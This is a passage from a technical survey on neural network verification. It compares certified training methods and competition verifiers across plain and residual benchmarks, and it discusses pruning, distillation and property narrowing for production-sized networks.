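With the shorter warm-up, CROWN-IBP came second on CNN-7 and standard IBP came second on both residual networks. With ten more epochs of warm-up, standard IBP came second on CNN-7 and CROWN-IBP came second on both residual networks. The length of the warm-up therefore affected second place as much as the choice of architecture did. Several of the gaps are only about 0.1 points, and the TinyImageNet runs were not repeated, so it is unclear how much of the difference there is due to chance.

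The winning method's stable first place is encouraging, but its developers also ran the comparison. They removed the Wide-ResNet's average pooling layer because the layer harmed all three methods. The verified errors come from interval bounds, so a stronger verifier could change the ranking. The results concern certified training and do not show how ordinarily trained plain and residual networks compare.

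### Later comparisons on CNN-7

Tuning can change how training methods rank, even on a single architecture. Mao and colleagues used six certified training methods to retrain CNN-7 with batch normalisation before every ReLU, and checked the resulting networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, CROWN-IBP ranked fifth of the six in published results, with 17.93% of images proved robust. After retuning, it ranked third with 22.14%.

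The lead of newer methods over IBP also shrank in the retuned comparison. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP's verified error was 8.15% higher than the best method's in the published results and 2.48% higher after retuning, both in relative terms.

The tendency of different networks to fail on the same images largely persisted after retuning. Of 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3, the verifier certified 9,180 on all six networks and 452 on none of them. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and about zero. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and verifiers. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the image, so results on a set of easy images may look good on many networks.

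Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing one result per method is a mistake. Certified training trades some ordinary accuracy for provable robustness, and each method has settings that control how much. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, kept the networks that no other trial beat on both measures, and then checked these networks with α,β-CROWN.

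On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP produced the best networks. SABR applies interval bounds to a small box around an attacked image, and MTL-IBP mixes an attack-based loss with an interval-based one. SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the most proofs by a small margin. At radius 8/255, all four methods in the study, including the original IBP, produced some of the best networks. IBP and CROWN-IBP were strongest where ordinary accuracy mattered more, which a single ranking would not have shown.

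The team also found that tuning on the test images, a common practice in this field, makes results look better than they are. Networks tuned on separate images always did worse. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 comparison unchanged and reduced the verification time for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours. An engineer ranking training methods on a new architecture may therefore not need long time limits.

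*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that its method has the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet among those it compares. It takes the other methods' figures from *CTBENCH* where they exist. Kaulen and colleagues found settings for MTL-IBP that improved on earlier results on the same dataset by about two points, which might narrow the new method's lead.

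### Withstanding attacks and being provable

One training method can rank above another when robustness is measured by proofs but below it when measured by attacks. An attack searches for a counterexample and may miss one, so the share of images that withstand it is an upper limit on true robustness, while the share that a verifier proves robust is a lower limit.

For adversarially trained networks, the share of images on which they withstand attacks can be far higher than the share a verifier can prove robust. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a CNN-7 trained with EDAC withstood strong attacks on 72.42% of images, but the verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with MTL-IBP withstood attacks on 67.69% and was proved robust on 64.41%. Li and colleagues found a similar gap to EDAC's on 200 images, where an adversarially trained network withstood attacks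 on 68.6% but the verifier proved only 1.5% robust.

When Li and colleagues pruned that network to 3% of its convolutional weights, the share of inputs proved robust rose to 23.5%, but the share that withstood attacks fell to 55.4%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 62.2%.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified and adversarial training using only attacks, on networks that included a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a Wide-ResNet for TinyImageNet. Adversarial training did better on both, with errors under attack up to 15 and 20 points lower. Its advantage under attack therefore appears on residual networks as well as on CNN-7. The exception was MNIST with box-shaped perturbations, where the best certified method had the lower error. The comparison did not measure how many images a verifier could prove robust on those residual networks.

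Xiao and colleagues obtained proofs for 19% of images on an adversarially trained MNIST network without batch normalisation. Their network was also much smaller, and they used a different verifier and gave it an hour per image, so the comparison cannot show whether batch normalisation caused the near-zero proof rates.

### The gap for ordinary training

The batch normalisation experiments described here used certified or adversarial training. None compared how much a verifier could prove about ordinarily trained networks with and without normalisation. The effect under ordinary training may even be the opposite of that under certified training, where normalisation helped by keeping neurons active that the interval loss would have switched off. Ordinary training has no interval loss, so that benefit may disappear, while normalisation still centres the ReLU's inputs and may leave more of them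 close to zero.

None of these experiments varied dropout either, and a small calculation shows why its effect is hard to guess. Suppose an output neuron receives two values of 1 and has to produce 2. It could use the weights 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. With dropout at a rate of one half, the output averages 2 either way, but its variance is 4 with the first pair of weights and 2 with the second. If the training loss is the squared error, this variance adds to the loss, so dropout favours equal weights.

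A verifier computes an equally wide interval in both cases if the two inputs have equally wide ranges, because the absolute weights add up to 2 each time. But the equal weights contain no zeros, and zeros helped make the networks of Xiao and colleagues easy to verify. In this example, dropout makes the weights less sparse without tightening the interval. A deep network could behave differently, because dropout also changes which neurons are active.

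The comparison of three architectures does not isolate skip connections, because the architectures also differed in depth, width and block design. Shi and colleagues calculated the effect of skip connections on an untrained network. If a branch's output intervals are as wide as its input intervals, adding the skipped value doubles the width, so ten such blocks multiply it by 1,024. The researchers suggest halving the weights after each addition to compensate.

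Training can greatly change this growth. A branch only has to learn a correction to its input, so its weights may stay small. If each branch's output interval is a tenth as wide as its input interval, ten blocks widen the interval by a factor of only 2.6. An engineer can locate a trained ResNet between these cases by computing the average interval width before and after each block.

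## Comparing verifier rankings on plain and residual networks

An engineer choosing a verifier for a residual network may have rankings only from plain networks. The competition results show how well choosing by those rankings would have worked, because several verifiers attempted both ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small fully connected networks, and TinyImageNet, whose network has eight residual blocks and batch normalisation.

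### Five verifiers on two benchmarks

The table shows results that Kaulen and colleagues published for the 2025 competition. Each entry gives the number of proofs plus the number of counterexamples, then the solve rate. The middle column is the plain image benchmark CORA, from the team behind the verifier of the same name.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (186 instances) | CORA benchmark (180) | TinyImageNet (200) |
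|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 47 (100%) | 22 + 131 (85.0%) | 137 + 38 (87.5%) |
| NeuralSAT | 139 + 47 (100%) | 21 + 131 (84.4%) | 116 + 37 (76.5%) |
| PyRAT | 139 + 46 (99.5%) | 20 + 128 (82.2%) | 68 + 35 (51.5%) |
| CORA | 137 + 46 (98.4%) | 19 + 124 (79.4%) | 0 + 5 (2.5%) |
| NNV | 71 + 39 (59.1%) | 19 + 57 (42.2%) | 0 + 1 (0.5%) |
| nnenum | 139 + 47 (100%) | 19 + 4 (12.8%) | did not enter |

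Five verifiers have results on both ACAS Xu and TinyImageNet. They rank in the same order on both, apart from a tie for first place on ACAS Xu, but the gaps between them are very different. CORA is 1.6 percentage points behind α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu and 85 points behind on TinyImageNet, where CORA proved nothing.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If verifier $i$ has rank $r_i$ on one benchmark and $s_i$ on the other, with tied verifiers sharing the average of their ranks, it is

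$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\ \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

The five verifiers' ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 and 5 on ACAS Xu and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on TinyImageNet, so Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 9.5/\sqrt{9.5 \times 10} = 0.97$.

Chance alone would produce agreement this close only 1.7% of the time, because five verifiers can finish in 120 orders and only two of those fit the ACAS Xu results. But the correlation ignores the size of the gaps, and on ACAS Xu only three of 186 instances separate the top four of these verifiers. A few different answers there could have changed most of the ranking.

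The correlation also leaves out nnenum, which tied for first place on ACAS Xu and did not enter TinyImageNet. If we count nnenum as solving nothing on TinyImageNet, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.39. That assumption is harsh, since nnenum might have solved some instances, but the 0.97 figure covers only verifiers whose developers thought they were ready for a residual network.

### The same drop on a plain benchmark

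Architecture alone does not explain nnenum's limits. It has limited support for residual networks and is absent from TinyImageNet, but it also came last of the six verifiers on the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons and no skip connections. If we place nnenum last on TinyImageNet, the six verifiers rank in the same order on both benchmarks, so CORA's correlation with ACAS Xu is also 0.39. Moving from one plain benchmark to another can therefore change a ranking as much as moving from a plain benchmark to a residual one.

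nnenum's low solve rate on this benchmark comes almost entirely from a weak search for counterexamples. It found 4, while α,β-CROWN found 131. It proved 19 properties, as many as CORA and NNV and three fewer than α,β-CROWN. nnenum also came second on VGGNet16, a plain network with 138 million parameters, where it solved 15 of 18 instances, so it can handle some large networks.

CORA and NNV, by contrast, each proved 19 properties on the plain image networks but none on TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN proved 137. Because their drop is in proofs, it could come from the residual architecture, but it could also come from several other differences between the benchmarks.

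### Other differences between the benchmarks

A verifier can do well on ACAS Xu with a method that is impractical for images. It can split a problem by dividing the range of an input instead of fixing the sign of a neuron. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so halving each range gives 32 smaller problems. The competition overview lists 9,408 inputs for TinyImageNet, and halving each of those ranges would give a number of problems more than 2,800 digits long. According to *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019), splitting inputs works better than splitting neurons only on small networks with few inputs.

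LinearizeNN helps separate the effect of input size from that of skip connections, because its networks have a skip connection but only four inputs. In 2025, six of the seven verifiers, including CORA and nnenum, solved all 60 instances. A skip connection alone therefore did not stop these six verifiers, although this one only copies the inputs to the output and is much simpler than eight residual blocks.

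The α,β-CROWN team removed instances that basic CROWN could prove from both of its ResNet benchmarks, which makes the gaps between verifiers look larger. Suppose the filter removed one instance for every one it kept, and that both α,β-CROWN and CORA could have proved all the removed ones. Their solve rates of 87.5% and 2.5% on the filtered set would become 93.75% and 51.25% on the full set, and the gap would shrink from 85 points to 42.5. In general, if a filter removes a fraction $q$ of the instances and a verifier could have solved all of those, its solve rate on the full set is $q + (1-q)s$, where $s$ is its rate on the filtered set. Gaps between such verifiers are therefore $1-q$ times as large on the full set.

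An engineer who wants to certify ordinary test images also has the easy instances that the benchmark filters out, so a weak result on TinyImageNet may understate a verifier's usefulness. However, the calculation assumes that weaker verifiers can handle the easy instances, and a verifier that runs out of memory on the network can't solve those either.

The team whose verifier won also proposed both ResNet benchmarks, and it trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN's bounds, which may favour verifiers that use similar bounds. The filter works partly against α,β-CROWN because it removes the instances that α,β-CROWN's simplest method can prove. Proposing a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good result on it, as the CORA team's verifier came fourth of six on the team's own benchmark in 2025.

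Teams know the networks and the kind of property when they choose their verifiers' settings, though the organisers have not yet published the final test instances. PyRAT and NNV use different methods for different benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team has worked with these ResNets since 2022. An engineer with a new network can't prepare this way. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, and it still came second on TinyImageNet, so its result may be a better guide to what an engineer would get with default settings.

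PyRAT and nnenum ran without a graphics card in 2025, while the other four verifiers in the table had one. The lack of one matters more for large convolutional networks than for ACAS Xu. It can't explain why CORA proved nothing, because CORA had a graphics card.

### NNV's result on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100, the other ResNet benchmark, has 200 instances on two networks. In 2025, under the exact scoring rule, which allowed no tolerance in counterexamples, NNV came first with 190 proofs. α,β-CROWN found 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, NNV proved only 71 of the 139 true properties.

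NNV and α,β-CROWN must also have contradicted each other on at least 19 of the 200 instances, because NNV's 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples add up to 219. Both still received full credit under the exact rule. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance, they counted exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. With a penalty of 150 points for each, NNV's score fell from 1,900 to −1,140, and it dropped from first place to last.

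A tolerance can make a near miss look like a violation, so the 19 penalties alone do not prove that NNV was wrong each time. But the exact rule credited false proofs on the 2025 SoundnessBench, where every instance has a counterexample. It credited CORA with 18 proofs and NeuralSAT with 12, and the tolerant rule penalised all 30.

NNV's result is probably due to conformal prediction, a statistical method that its developers added for larger networks and inputs. They state that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. The published results do not show which method produced each answer, but an ordinary proof method that struggled on ACAS Xu would be unlikely to prove almost twice as many ResNet properties as α,β-CROWN.

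In its basic form, conformal prediction draws random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on them and records how far each output is from a reference value. After 999 inputs, the chance that another random input gives a larger deviation than any recorded is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound gives little information about an input that an attacker chooses. If the inputs that break a property make up one millionth of the allowed set, 999 random inputs will miss them all about 99.9% of the time. The robustness property would then be false even though the probabilistic statement was correct.

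NNV's answers also show that a correlation based on five verifiers is fragile. If we rank the five by points, the correlation between ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 is −0.21 under the exact rule and 0.82 with the tolerance, even though the networks, verifiers and answers are the same.

### Results from 2026

Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 verifiers in 2026. The table shows solve rates for 11 of them on ACAS Xu, the CORA benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen's new benchmark of certified image classifiers, and CIFAR-100. Only the CIFAR-100 networks have skip connections. A dash means the organisers list no result.

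| Verifier | ACAS Xu | CORA benchmark | Certified classifiers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 84.4% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 79.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4% | 83.9% | 33.3% | 68.5% |
| Bright | 96.2% | 82.8% | – | 61.0% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 83.3% | 26.7% | 59.5% |
| NNV | 95.2% | 57.8% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| ACT | 95.7% | 3.3% | – | 24.5% |
| SuperSimple | 49.5% | 81.7% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
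| n2v | 63.4% | 80.6% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| CORA | 98.9% | 77.8% | – | – |
| nnenum | 98.4% | 12.2% | – | – |

The broad pattern is the same as in 2025. α,β-CROWN is first or joint first on all four benchmarks, and verifiers with similar results on ACAS Xu are further apart on CIFAR-100. CORA solved 98.9% of ACAS Xu and entered CIFAR-100, but it is missing from the CIFAR-100 results, which omit any verifier that timed out on every instance. nnenum gained some support for residual connections but did not enter CIFAR-100.

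The finer order did not carry over. PyRAT tied for first on ACAS Xu but came fifth on CIFAR-100, behind NeuralSAT and Bright, which both solved fewer ACAS Xu instances. For the five verifiers compared in 2025, the correlation between ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 results is only 0.41 if we count CORA as solving no CIFAR-100 instances. Small changes in the ACAS Xu results account for much of the drop from the 0.97 correlation with TinyImageNet. NeuralSAT solved three fewer ACAS Xu instances than in 2025, while PyRAT and CORA each solved one more, which moved NeuralSAT from joint first to fourth among the five.

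With more verifiers, we can also check how much rankings change when both benchmarks are plain. Nine verifiers have results on ACAS Xu, the CORA benchmark and CIFAR-100:

| Pair of benchmarks | Nine verifiers | With CORA added |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu and CORA benchmark (both plain) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 (plain and residual) | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The last column again counts the verifier CORA as solving nothing on CIFAR-100. Either way, the ACAS Xu ranking predicts the ranking on the residual benchmark about as well as it predicts the ranking on another plain one. Skip connections and batch normalisation may still affect particular verifiers, but these rankings do not show an effect beyond the usual variation between benchmarks.

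Verifiers can also differ widely on networks without skip connections. On the certified classifiers, α,β-CROWN leads PyRAT by 36.6 points and NNV by 58.3, compared with 20.5 and 27.5 on CIFAR-100. Kaulen deliberately included many slow instances, and α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds or timed out on 60% of the instances. Difficult instances widen the gaps between verifiers whether or not the network is residual, so the wide gaps on the filtered ResNet benchmarks may be due more to the choice of instances than to the architecture.

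SuperSimple, which uses CROWN bounds without splitting, shows the same effect. On the unfiltered CORA benchmark, it proved 21 properties, four fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, it found the same 33 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 filter had already removed every property that basic CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card, so some of its failures may be timeouts.

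NNV changed more than any other returning verifier, so a year-old ranking would have been a poor guide to its performance on plain or residual networks. Its solve rate on ACAS Xu rose from 59.1% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-100, its claimed proofs fell from 190 to 93, and it also found 12 counterexamples and received no penalties.

A new verifier, Vibecheck, also came second overall and solved only two fewer CIFAR-100 instances than α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. No earlier ranking could have included it, so an engineer should check the newest results for a similar network before choosing a verifier.

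Comparisons between years need care because some benchmarks draw new instances each year. On Collins RUL CNN, for example, a complete set of answers had 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples in 2025, but 45 and 17 in 2026. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its solve rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.0% to 68.5%. If that listing is correct, the increase came from different images or a different setup, so an increase of that size between years does not necessarily mean that a verifier has improved.

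### A study of 79 networks

The competition measures verifiers after their developers have prepared them for known benchmarks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a study led by researchers at Leiden University, instead evaluates verifiers from a practitioner's point of view. The researchers assembled 79 networks and ran several CPU- and GPU-based verifiers on them.

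The study used the Shapley value to measure each verifier's contribution to a group. This is the average number of extra instances a verifier solves when it joins, taken over every order in which the group could form. Suppose verifier A solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and verifier B solves 3 and 4. A adds three instances if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. B's value is 1.5. B has the lower solve rate, but only B solves instance 4.

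The study found that the best verifiers complement one another, which is a reason to run more than one on a new network, particularly when the available ranking comes from a different architecture. The finding covers variation across the whole collection and does not isolate the effect of skip connections. The study also predates the newest verifiers, and α,β-CROWN's lead in the 2026 competition suggests that a second verifier may now add less on familiar benchmarks.

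### Transferring a branching rule

An engineer might want to transfer only one part of a verifier, such as the rule that decides which unstable neuron to split next. A good choice of neuron can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. The most thorough rule, strong branching, tries many splits and keeps the one that improves the bounds most, but it takes too much computation for regular use.

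Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Its input is the network being verified, represented as a graph with a node for each neuron and the weights on the edges. Each node starts with information such as the neuron's bounds and bias. The graph neural network passes information forwards and backwards through the layers several times, then scores every possible split.

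To rank splits for training, they measured how far each one moves the lower bound towards zero. If the bound is $l<0$ before the split and $l_1$ and $l_2$ in the two resulting cases, the improvement is

$$\frac{\min(l_1,0)+\min(l_2,0)-2l}{-2l}.$$

A split that turns a bound of −1 into −0.4 and 0.2 scores $(-0.4+0+2)/2 = 0.8$. A score of 1 means both cases are proved. If the graph network's choice improves the bound too little during verification, the verifier uses a simpler hand-written rule instead.

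The training network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and classified CIFAR-10 images. Lu and Kumar then tested the learned rule, without retraining it, on a network with wider layers and on another with more layers. The table compares the learned rule with BaBSR, the best hand-written rule available at the time, with the same bounding method for both. The number of branches is an average over properties that all the compared methods solved, and the times also include timeouts.

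| Test network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, learned rule | Time, BaBSR | Time, learned rule | Timeouts, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easy properties | 579 | 286 | 545 s | 273 s | 0.2% |
| Original, medium properties | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 0.4% |
| Wider | 843 | 387 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 12.7% |
| Deeper | 417 | 209 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 4.8% |

The reduction in branches carried over well, at 54% on the wider network and 50% on the deeper one. The time saving was slightly smaller than on the original network, at about 43% on both. The learned rule was less reliable on the larger networks, where it timed out on 12.7% and 4.8% of properties. BaBSR solved every property, but only because Lu and Kumar had used it to select them, so the timeout comparison is biased in its favour.

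Fine-tuning the graph network during verification reduced the timeouts to 9.5% and 4.0%. Fine-tuning updates the network whenever the hand-written rule has to replace one of its choices, so the network adapts to the property being verified.

All three networks were plain and shared a dataset and a robust training method. Lu and Kumar expect their approach to work on other architectures if the data, node information and bounding method stay similar, but they tested only changes in width and depth. Their forward pass updates each layer using only the layer before it. In a residual network, skip connections also add values from earlier layers, so the update would need another term before anyone could test the rule there.

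## Judging results for networks of production size

Lu and Kumar's branching rule kept most of its advantage on wider and deeper networks, but these were still small compared with many networks in everyday use. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances in 2025, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. VGG-16 has no batch normalisation or skip connections, so the result shows that verifiers can prove properties of a very large plain network. How much those proofs cover depends on how much of the image was allowed to change.

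### Small changes to a large image

VGG-16 takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. In the benchmark's original version, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the properties ranged from changing a single pixel to changing more than 95,000 of these numbers. The benchmark left out changes to the whole image because they caused a problem in the program that read the property files. In the 2025 description, the range extends to all 150,528 numbers, but the description does not specify how many of the 18 instances change only a few pixels, or by how much.

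Verifying a single-pixel property is a small problem even when the network is large. VGG-16's first layer applies 3 × 3 filters in 64 channels, so changing one pixel can affect nine positions per channel, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons in the layer keep fixed values, so they can't be unstable. The affected patch grows from layer to layer, but all the variation in it comes from the pixel's three colour values.

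Such a property is also more likely to be true on a large image. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that changes one pixel after another until the network makes a mistake. The attack had to change more pixels to fool VGG-16 than to fool a CIFAR-10 network, which the paper attributes to the larger image and the deeper network. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and about a fifty-thousandth of a VGG-16 image.

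*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) had already reported proofs about small input sets for VGG-16 and the slightly deeper VGG-19, which are networks of this size.

### Seven benchmarks compared

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on VGGNet16 and six other benchmarks. The dash for YOLO replaces an unreliable entry in the competition's overview.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
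|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | One pixel to all 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CCTSDB | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| YOLO | – | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

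The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of their instances, PyRAT 41.5% and NeuralSAT 33.5%. Skip connections are only one possible reason. Attention adds nonlinear operations that VGG-16 lacks, every input value can change, and the time limit was 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16. As with its ResNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team had also removed the images that were easy to verify with simple bounds and most of those for which an attack found a counterexample.

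The cGAN benchmark also includes vision transformers, in networks of up to 68 million parameters. Three verifiers solved all 21 of its instances. However, each network generates an image from five numbers and then estimates the distance to a vehicle in that image, so verification involves only five inputs.

On the YOLO benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 properties. The benchmark network has a much smaller main body than the real detector. It was also trained adversarially with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, a combination that made Xiao and colleagues' networks much easier to verify. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a full-size detector with ordinary training could be verified.

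Verifiers solved instances of the Collins Aerospace and traffic-sign benchmarks only by finding counterexamples, so the solve rates of 100% and 95.6% could easily mislead a reader who looked at nothing else. To find a counterexample, a verifier only has to run the network and follow its gradients, as training does, so the search can succeed on networks too large for it to compute tight bounds. All six Collins Aerospace properties were false, so that benchmark cannot show whether a proof about such a network is feasible. At least seven of the nine traffic-sign instances at the smallest radius were also false.

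More teams are now willing to attempt these networks. Ladner and colleagues list VGGNet16, ViT, YOLO and Traffic Signs Recognition in the regular track for 2026. All four were in the extended track in 2025.

### What makes proof expensive

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. About 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters are in one fully connected layer, which has only 4,096 neurons. Branch and bound splits on unstable neurons, so this layer adds at most 4,096 candidates. The first convolution has fewer than 2,000 parameters but 3.2 million neurons, so it can add up to 3.2 million.

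How many of those neurons are unstable depends on the size of the perturbation. *VNN* (2023) reports tests of small MNIST networks at five perturbation sizes. For one network with two layers of 100 neurons, the share of images proved robust fell from 85% at the smallest size to 33.5% and 3.5% at the next two, and to zero at the two largest.

Verifying larger perturbations also takes more time and memory. On the largest of three MNIST networks in the ImageStars experiments, tripling the perturbation setting from 0.005 to 0.015 raised the verification time from 123 to 1,523 seconds. An older method, which represents sets of values as polytopes, took 1,872 seconds at the smallest setting and ran out of memory at the two larger settings.

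Memory can be the first limit when verifying VGG-16. Each of the 4,096 neurons in its first fully connected layer can depend on the whole image. Expressing one set of bounds for them in terms of the first convolution's 3.2 million neurons takes about 13 billion coefficients, or 53 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The graphics card that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes. A verifier can process the neurons in batches, but this takes longer. It can also leave out neurons with fixed values, so a property that changes few pixels needs much less memory.

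### Options when a network is too large

An engineer whose verifier runs out of time or memory can change the property, the network or the kind of guarantee.

| Option | Network that the guarantee covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the property | The original | The output is correct for every input in a smaller set |
| Retrain for provability | The retrained network | The full property |
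| Prune | The pruned network | The full property |
| Distil into a simpler network | The new network | The full property |
| Accept a probabilistic guarantee | The original, or a randomised version of it | Failures are rare for a stated distribution of inputs |

After retraining, pruning or distillation, the engineer has to deploy the new network.

### Narrowing the property

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests a very narrow property: whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, 94 of them with proofs, on convolutional networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The proofs fully cover these movements, but a real robot's camera will move much further.

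Another approach is to describe realistic changes with a few numbers instead of letting every pixel vary. In the Dist Shift benchmark, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to a classifier. The image stays fixed, and only the numbers that control the shearing change. Three verifiers solved all 72 instances in 2025. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, not real distortions it has not learned.

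### Retraining and pruning

Certified training can greatly reduce verification time, as GPUPoly's results on 18-layer ResNets showed, but it usually lowers accuracy. *VNN* describes a gentler method that adjusts an existing network to make it easier to verify. On the 2 × 100 network, this method raised the share of images proved robust from 33.5% to 85% at the second-smallest perturbation, but only from zero to 2% at the largest.

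Pruning removes parts of a trained network and then trains the rest a little more. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of pruning, one that removes whole neurons and one that sets individual weights to zero. They used MNIST networks with batch normalisation, which they folded before verification. They gave each verifier 10 minutes per problem, with 19 problems for Marabou and 20 each for MIPVerify and ERAN. The table shows the results for the smaller network after the heaviest pruning.

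| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Removing neurons helped the verifiers more, even though it left more weights, because these complete verifiers need extra variables and constraints for each ReLU. It also made the network less robust, nearly halving the share of images that withstood an attack. The verifiers could answer more often, but some of their answers were counterexamples.

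The gains also depended on network size. On a second network with 224 hidden neurons, removing 90% of the weights let Marabou solve nine problems, but MIPVerify and ERAN still solved none. With half of the neurons removed, the three verifiers solved only one problem between them. These networks are thousands of times smaller than VGG-16, so the results give little idea of how much pruning a production network would need.

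### Distilling a network into a simpler one

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes R4V, a tool that simplifies the teacher's architecture and then trains a student with the simpler design. R4V can drop layers, shrink them, or remove the skip path from a residual block.

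The tests of R4V used DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, a residual network that steers a drone and predicts collisions. The steering properties required the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when each pixel changed by at most 2. The verifier Neurify spent an average of 5.6 hours per property on the ten DAVE-2 properties without proving or disproving any of them.

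The team then looked for a student that differed little from the teacher and for which Neurify could settle every property within three hours. The table shows several of the students. The error is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's steering outputs.

| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Error relative to teacher | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
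| Two fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 |
| Two convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 |
| Four convolutional layers dropped | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10 |
| Only one computing layer left | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 |

The best student had only 1.5% fewer neurons than the teacher, yet Neurify proved all ten properties on it, 3.6 times as fast as on the teacher. Dropping two convolutional layers removed more neurons, but Neurify gave fewer answers. Each student also had newly trained weights, so the improvement may be partly due to training rather than the missing layers.

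The teacher's mean squared error against the correct steering angles was 0.008. If both errors come from the same images, the best student's error against the correct angles could be as high as 0.021, but it could also be lower than the teacher's. These figures are averages, so they do not limit how far the two networks can differ on a particular image.

The 11-neuron student shows the danger of choosing a network by its solve rate alone. Its error is far too large, but verification settled all its properties in seconds. A network that ignored the image and always steered straight ahead would be perfectly stable and would satisfy these properties wherever the road was nearly straight.

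To make the student network for DroNet, the team dropped the opening layers and two of the three residual blocks, and removed the skip path from the remaining block. The student's steering error relative to the teacher was 0.020, and its relative accuracy on collisions was 97.9%. ERAN could not read the original network, but it returned an answer for all 20 properties of the student in about 10 minutes each. The team counted eight properties as true and 12 as false, but ERAN was running as an incomplete verifier, so some of those 12 may be unproved rather than false.

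A complete verifier, Planet, settled only three properties of another DroNet student, even after the team had shrunk its input from 200 × 200 to 10 × 10 pixels, which removes most of the detail in the original image.

Distilling each student network took about 11 hours. Distillation was originally meant in part to remove layers that verifiers did not support, but leading tools now support residual blocks. An engineer with a network like DroNet can therefore try to verify the original before training a replacement.

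### Probabilistic guarantees

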